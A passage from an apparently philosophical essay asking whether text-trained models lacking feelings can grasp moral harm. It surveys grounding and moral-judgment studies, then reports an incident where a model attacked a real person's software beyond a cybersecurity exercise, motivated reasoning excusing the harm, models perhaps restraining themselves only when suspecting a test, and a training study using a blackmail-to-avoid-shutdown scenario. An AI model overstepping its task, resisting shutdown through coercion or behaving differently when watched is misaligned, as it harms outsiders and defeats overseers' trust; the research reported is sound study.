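Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a general version of this objection with a story about an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands, learns to predict their messages, and starts to impersonate one of them. They argue that the octopus's messages have no connection with what the people are talking about, because it has never seen either island. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey, conducted before the current models, in which about half of researchers on language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

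One reply, which the same work credits to Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, is that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Nobody has perceived justice, a prime number or a quark, but people understand those words through other words. This reply is more persuasive for some of Ana's words than for others. "Betrayal" is connected with promising, relying and owing, and text is full of those connections, while "humiliating" probably depends more on the feeling.

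Another reply is that speakers can borrow a word's reference from the community that uses it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it, because others before them used the name for it. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words may be connected to the world by the same history of use. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) describes a similar argument by Koch, which covers proper names and what he calls paradigm terms. It isn't obvious that "wrong" works like a proper name or a paradigm term.

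*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts that reference depends on facts outside the speaker's head but denies that a history of use is enough. Saul Kripke, whose work inspired the borrowing view, thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people they learned it from. If a model has no intentions, it can't borrow reference in this way. *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) argues that bare language models lack understanding because they perform only linguistic tasks. But it argues that chatbots, whose tasks can concern the world, could share human concepts while understanding them incompletely, as many people do.

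Kauppinen allowed that someone can partly grasp a concept by deferring to others about how to apply it. Such a person stays open to correction. If Ben learns that he has been using "humiliate" for mild embarrassment, he will change how he uses it. A model also defers to others, because training makes it follow the usage of everyone who wrote its training text. But Reynolds notes that when a user corrects a model, the correction normally lasts only for that conversation unless external memory preserves it.

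If a model does have borrowed concepts, the fourth premise seems true of a good part of what Ana's anger detected. People can know on her word that the colleague used a confidence to get a laugh, that this was a betrayal, and that he may do it again. It would be surprising if people had to learn the word "betrayal" from their own experience before they could use it to know anything.

Huang (2026), in *I Feel I Need to Think about It*, defends using medical or technical means to alter people's moral emotions, arguing that some feelings give access to moral knowledge they might not otherwise attain. This could mean that somebody must have the feeling before anyone can know the truth it reveals, which is compatible with the fourth premise because that person can then tell everyone else. Huang's claim contradicts the premise only if it means that each person must have the feeling themselves.

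The premise also fails if moral judgements are sentiments, as some non-cognitivists think. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) observes that emotivism seems poorly suited to analysing the ethics of AI systems.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue in *Artificial Persons* that a system without feelings could in principle have a sense of justice. Following John Rawls, they define this as the capacity to understand, apply and act from fair terms of cooperation. They don't think current systems have it, or that it will appear without deliberate design. But if they are right, a lack of feeling isn't what prevents today's models from having it.

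### Before anyone has felt it

All four premises could be true and a learner could still have no testimony to learn from when something happens for the first time. Imagine a firm that lets people telephone a copy of a dead relative's voice. A woman rings her mother most evenings for a year, then discovers the firm has been softening her mother's opinions to keep customers happy. If she is the first person to go through this, no one has yet written about how it feels.

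Millière and Buckner distinguish interpolation, which is handling cases similar to those in a system's training, from extrapolation, which is handling cases unlike any of them. Sceptics say that language models succeed mostly at interpolation, and point out that rewording a familiar problem can make them fail. But many novel situations need only interpolation. For example, a learner that has absorbed accounts of forged letters and broken promises can draw on them when considering the case of the dead mother's voice.

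Older cases can support different conclusions. It isn't clear whether the softened opinions are more like forging a letter from someone's mother, which is a betrayal, or retouching her photograph for the funeral, which may be a kindness. The daughter could learn more by picking up the phone. She might discover that she doesn't mind, or that she is horrified because she can no longer remember what her mother really thought. Her first reaction could be mistaken, as Ana's was when she thought nobody would ever take her seriously again, but it would still be evidence that didn't exist before she had it.

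A model might correctly predict her reaction from what it has learned about other people's. That would be an achievement, and her friends could do no more before she rang. But friends who ring their own dead mothers can check the prediction against what they feel, while the model can check it only against someone's report.

Reynolds's account implies that once training has ended, a new fact can reach a model's answers only through a live source, such as a search of recent documents or a user who describes what happened. The daughter could end the wait by supplying the missing record in a single message. If she is ashamed of the calls and tells nobody, the model will keep comparing her case with forged letters.

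## What text-trained models have been shown to know about harm and trust

A model with no record of the daughter's phone calls might still judge more familiar harms and betrayals well. Researchers have tested this, though much more often for harm than for trust. If no current model feels anything, lack of feeling can't explain why one model fails where another succeeds. That difference must come from something else, such as their size or training. Lack of feeling is a better explanation when every model fails in the same way and more text doesn't help.

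### How bad a word sounds

Psychologists have asked people to rate thousands of words. Some ratings are about emotion, such as how pleasant or unpleasant a thing is. Others are about the senses and the body, such as how much people experience a thing by smell or use their hands to deal with it.

Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings with those of language models in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to *The Grounding Gap* (2026), the models agreed strongly with people on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, and less well on those that were related. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) had similarly suggested that models can learn about emotion from language alone, but gain only "impoverished sensorimotor knowledge" that way.

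People often write about how bad things made them feel, but they seldom write that a hammer is something you hold. A model may therefore be better at rating how unpleasant "humiliation" is than at identifying which part of the body goes with "hammer". This might be surprising, since a feeling seems at least as private as a smell.

This is evidence about weight, because placing harms on a scale is part of knowing how much they matter. It is hardly evidence about a grasp of badness, because the patients who had never felt pain also gave normal ratings to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller.

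The obvious explanation for the models' poorer ratings for the senses is that models have no senses. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes the result as consistent with this explanation, but also cites a later study in which Wu and colleagues trained models further on some of the human ratings. The models' performance improved substantially, although they still had no senses. They may have done poorly at first partly because they hadn't learned how people use the scale. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) point out that people, too, learn concepts from patterns in language, as well as from seeing, tasting and grasping things.

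Rating tasks cover only the properties that researchers choose to ask about. *The Grounding Gap* used a more open test, in which people or models list a concept's properties themselves. When people do this for abstract nouns, they mention sensations, social situations and feelings. For emotions, they rely more on what goes on inside the body, such as a racing heart. Across 21 models, the researchers found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts.

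Lack of feeling is a more plausible explanation here because the gap appeared across so many models. But the researchers also found features inside Google's Gemma models related to the senses, internal states and social life. So a model may represent what shame does to the body without using that information as a person would when saying what shame is. Similarly, the blind participants in Connolly's study could name the colours of fruits but didn't use colour to sort them.

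The models and the people may also have understood the task differently. A person asked about humiliation may think of a particular occasion, while a model trained to be helpful may give something closer to a dictionary definition.

### Judging other people's quarrels

On one Reddit forum, people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum gives researchers a large supply of everyday cases that many people have already voted on.

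*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, by Mohammad Saim and Tianyu Jiang, describes two recent comparisons between models and people. In 2025, Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen tested models on dilemmas from the forum and found that the models overlooked emotional cues people used to reach a verdict. In 2026, Giuseppe Russo and colleagues found that models drew on a narrower set of moral values than people did. The models also agreed with people much less often when people were more divided.

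The drop in agreement is hard to interpret, because when people are evenly split about a quarrel, even a perfect judge will disagree with half of them. The narrower set of values is more worrying, because it concerns the reasons for a judgment. A model could correctly say that the colleague wronged Ana but mention only the harm, when she also cared about loyalty. It would then be likely to misjudge a case where somebody was disloyal but nobody was harmed.

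A lack of feeling could explain the narrowness, since someone who had felt betrayed might be quicker to think of loyalty. The second stage of training could also explain it. If developers reward answers that few people object to, a model may learn to give only the reasons that nearly everyone accepts, even if its training text contained others.

Another kind of test comes closer to measuring the abilities Hills describes. ETHICS, a collection of moral questions that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, includes groups of four claims that differ only in the reason given. In one group, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your birthday or your anniversary, but not because his brother has died or because you cheated on him. For a model to get all four right, its answers have to depend on how each reason bears on the conclusion, not just on an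 association between dinner and good behaviour.

In 2020, models could only partly predict people's answers to questions in the collection. Saim and Jiang used 1,008 of the harder claims to test whether a more recent model's judgement changes when someone adds a feeling to the story.

### Pride, fear and a purebred puppy

Saim and Jiang took thousands of situations from the Reddit forum, such as buying a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They made two new versions of each by adding an emotion, for instance "Feeling joy" or "Feeling remorse", without changing the act. Seven models then rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 to 7. In the paper's opening illustration, adding pride to a situation raised a model's rating and adding fear lowered it.

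The table shows how far the average rating moved. For the open models, the number before the B is the approximate size in billions of adjustable settings. OpenAI and Google don't publish sizes for GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, but both are among the more capable models in the table. The last row comes from four people who rated 100 of the situations.

| Who rated the situations | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
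|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The two smallest models' ratings shifted a lot in the direction of the emotion. The most capable models' ratings barely changed on average, although GPT-5.1's ratings of individual situations fairly often rose or fell by most of a point. Only four of the seven models gave higher ratings for positive emotions and lower ones for negative emotions. Two of the others gave slightly higher ratings for both, as the four people did.

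Individual emotions didn't always have the expected effect. Remorse led the models to judge acts more acceptable, presumably because a remorseful person knows they have done something questionable. Pride, joy and relief sometimes led the models to judge acts less acceptable.

These results are mainly about weight, since most of the changes were in how bad an act seemed. But an emotion could also change the verdict. Adding a negative emotion made Llama-3.1-8B rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of the groups of four claims, and GPT-5.1 in 3%.

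Lack of feeling is a poor explanation of the failure, because GPT-5.1 presumably feels no more than Llama-3.1-8B, yet it was far harder to mislead. A small model seems to have learned that words like "joy" often accompany acts people approve of, while a more capable one has also learned when that association is irrelevant. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best models may do better still.

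Some of the changes may not have been mistakes. One of the sentence patterns, "Out of [emotion]", turns the feeling into a motive, and cutting your daughter off from the internet out of anger is morally different from doing it out of compassion. Four people are also too few to show how people in general would respond. One of them responded like most of the models, and another rated the acts 0.85 points more acceptable with a negative emotion.

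Saim and Jiang leave open whether GPT-5.1 is steady because it understands which feelings matter or because it gives them all too little weight. Their result could therefore be compatible with Sachdeva and van Nuenen's. A model might give too much weight to the label "Feeling fear" and still fail to detect the fear in a long story that never uses the word.

In these experiments, the feeling belonged to the person who did the act, and the question was whether it should excuse or condemn them. Ana's humiliation matters as evidence of the harm the colleague did to her. A model that took her humiliation seriously and ignored the colleague's cheerfulness would be doing what she hoped, but these experiments don't test whether any model does this.

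### Knowing that someone would be hurt

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, was testing Anthropic's model Mythos 5 on a cybersecurity exercise when the model went beyond the exercise and attacked a real person's software project. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the attack was serious but caused no real-world harm. It was the worst of several such events. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of the 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

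Mythos 5 had described the person as part of the simulation, so it might not have known what it was doing. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*) replayed the situation in a safe simulation and gave the model up to sixteen pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise.

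Once the model had about four pieces of information, it usually said, when asked, that an attack would hurt a real person and was outside the limits of the task. But even with all sixteen, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

Of the five things Ana might pass on, Mythos 5 had the verdict but seems to have lacked the pull to act on it. An instruction mostly made up for this, and Ana's "If he does it to someone else, speak up" might do the same for Ben. But a model that responded to the harm itself wouldn't have needed the instruction.

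Other models behaved as Mythos 5 did. Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because the researchers found a clear mismatch in just three of the models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

The patient EVR could also give good answers about situations he then handled badly, but he couldn't choose between his options, whereas Mythos 5 chose readily and produced excuses. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of bad argument for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. The researchers call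 this a form of motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task.

This behaviour looks like what Kauppinen had in mind when he called the felt grasp of wrongness a "rationalization-stopper". A model without feelings has nothing to stop it from explaining away the harm to the victim. This may be the best evidence from language models that something is missing without the feeling.

However, other models did stop. In a second study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 invented scenarios where they could attack somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 attempted to complete an attack in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5 in 1%. If none of these models feels anything, feeling can't explain the difference between them.

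The later models may not really be better behaved. They suspected a test of their conduct much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs, and they may have held back for that reason. But that would not support blaming misconduct on a lack of feeling, since it would mean that a model with no feelings can restrain itself when it has some other reason to.

The researchers tentatively suggest that training rewards models for completing tasks, and that lessons about good conduct carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult jobs. This explanation seems at least as good as a lack of feeling, and it would apply to people too. An ambitious employee with normal feelings can know that the company is harming its customers and say so if a friend asks, but not think about it at work.

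In many of the runs, the question of harm never came up at all. Among the runs in which a model attacked, the proportion that mentioned possible harm to real people anywhere in the model's written reasoning was between 11% and 57%, depending on the model. The rest of the time, the model seems to have gone ahead without considering it. This is the weakness that Hills's list of abilities doesn't cover. (The written reasoning may not be a full record, either. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their thinking.)

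Models also differed in why they held back. When Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 didn't attack, the main reason given in its reasoning was that the attack would be harmful or outside the task. For Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the main reason was a practical obstacle. GPT-5.5 never attempted to complete an attack in the 100 scenarios, but since it held back mainly because of such obstacles, this record doesn't show that it would do so without them.

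The results also affect whether people can trust a model based on its answers. Anyone who had asked Mythos 5 whether attacking the maintainer would be wrong, and used its answer to predict the model's behavior, would have been badly mistaken.

### Teaching with reasons and stories

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's behavior by changing its training data. They worked mainly with older Anthropic models, which had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer about an affair.

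Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also thought about its ethics and values before declining reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%.

Good verdicts had a small effect on conduct but a large one when they came with reasons, roughly as Hills would expect of a human pupil.

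Another kind of training worked as well as the large set of examples with one twenty-eighth as much text. In this training text, a person described their own ethical problem, and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. Training a model to advise other people improved its own behavior in situations that looked quite different. The model also scored better on a wider assessment of its conduct, whereas models trained on cases like the tests improved mostly on the tests.

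The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, even when the problems were the same. As a final step, a model rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave and why. The misconduct rate was 19% without this step and about 1% with it.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and rewrote the advice itself, guided by the constitution, so it could already produce the reasons it later learned from. The main problem before the training was that those reasons had too little influence on what it did. In terms of Ana's pages, the experiment strengthened the pull to act by rehearsing the reasons.

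Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, together with stories in which AIs behave well. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Few of the stories were related to blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. The stories described the AI character's thoughts and how it dealt with its emotions, which the researchers hoped would show why it acted as it did.

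This is the closest anyone has come to testing whether a learner without feelings can benefit from fiction. The stories helped, but the researchers don't know whether the emotional descriptions contributed, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked equally well. One could find out by training another model on the same stories without the descriptions of the characters' inner lives.

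Lack of feeling doesn't seem to be the best explanation of the original misconduct, since training on more text removed most of it. Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the earlier training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and rarely showed the model using software tools on its own. One could reply that the new text gave the model something that functions like a feeling. If so, a reader who lacks it could also acquire it from text.

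These results are compatible with Hlobil's argument that telling people what is good doesn't make them better, because training is not much like telling. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 a statement to take into account, that its target was real, and it behaved as before. Kutasov and colleagues changed the model itself by adjusting its settings over thousands of examples. That is more like the practice by which Hlobil thinks a child may acquire good habits, though the model's practice is all in words.

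Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend, often carries over poorly to new situations. Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By May, Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, so Mythos 5 had presumably also learned from reasons and stories, though these didn't protect the maintainer.

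Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without adopting its values. They were reassured to find that the models that remembered it best also tended to behave best. But the trained models answered questions about values differently when asked "What does Claude think?" than when asked "What do you think?", and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.
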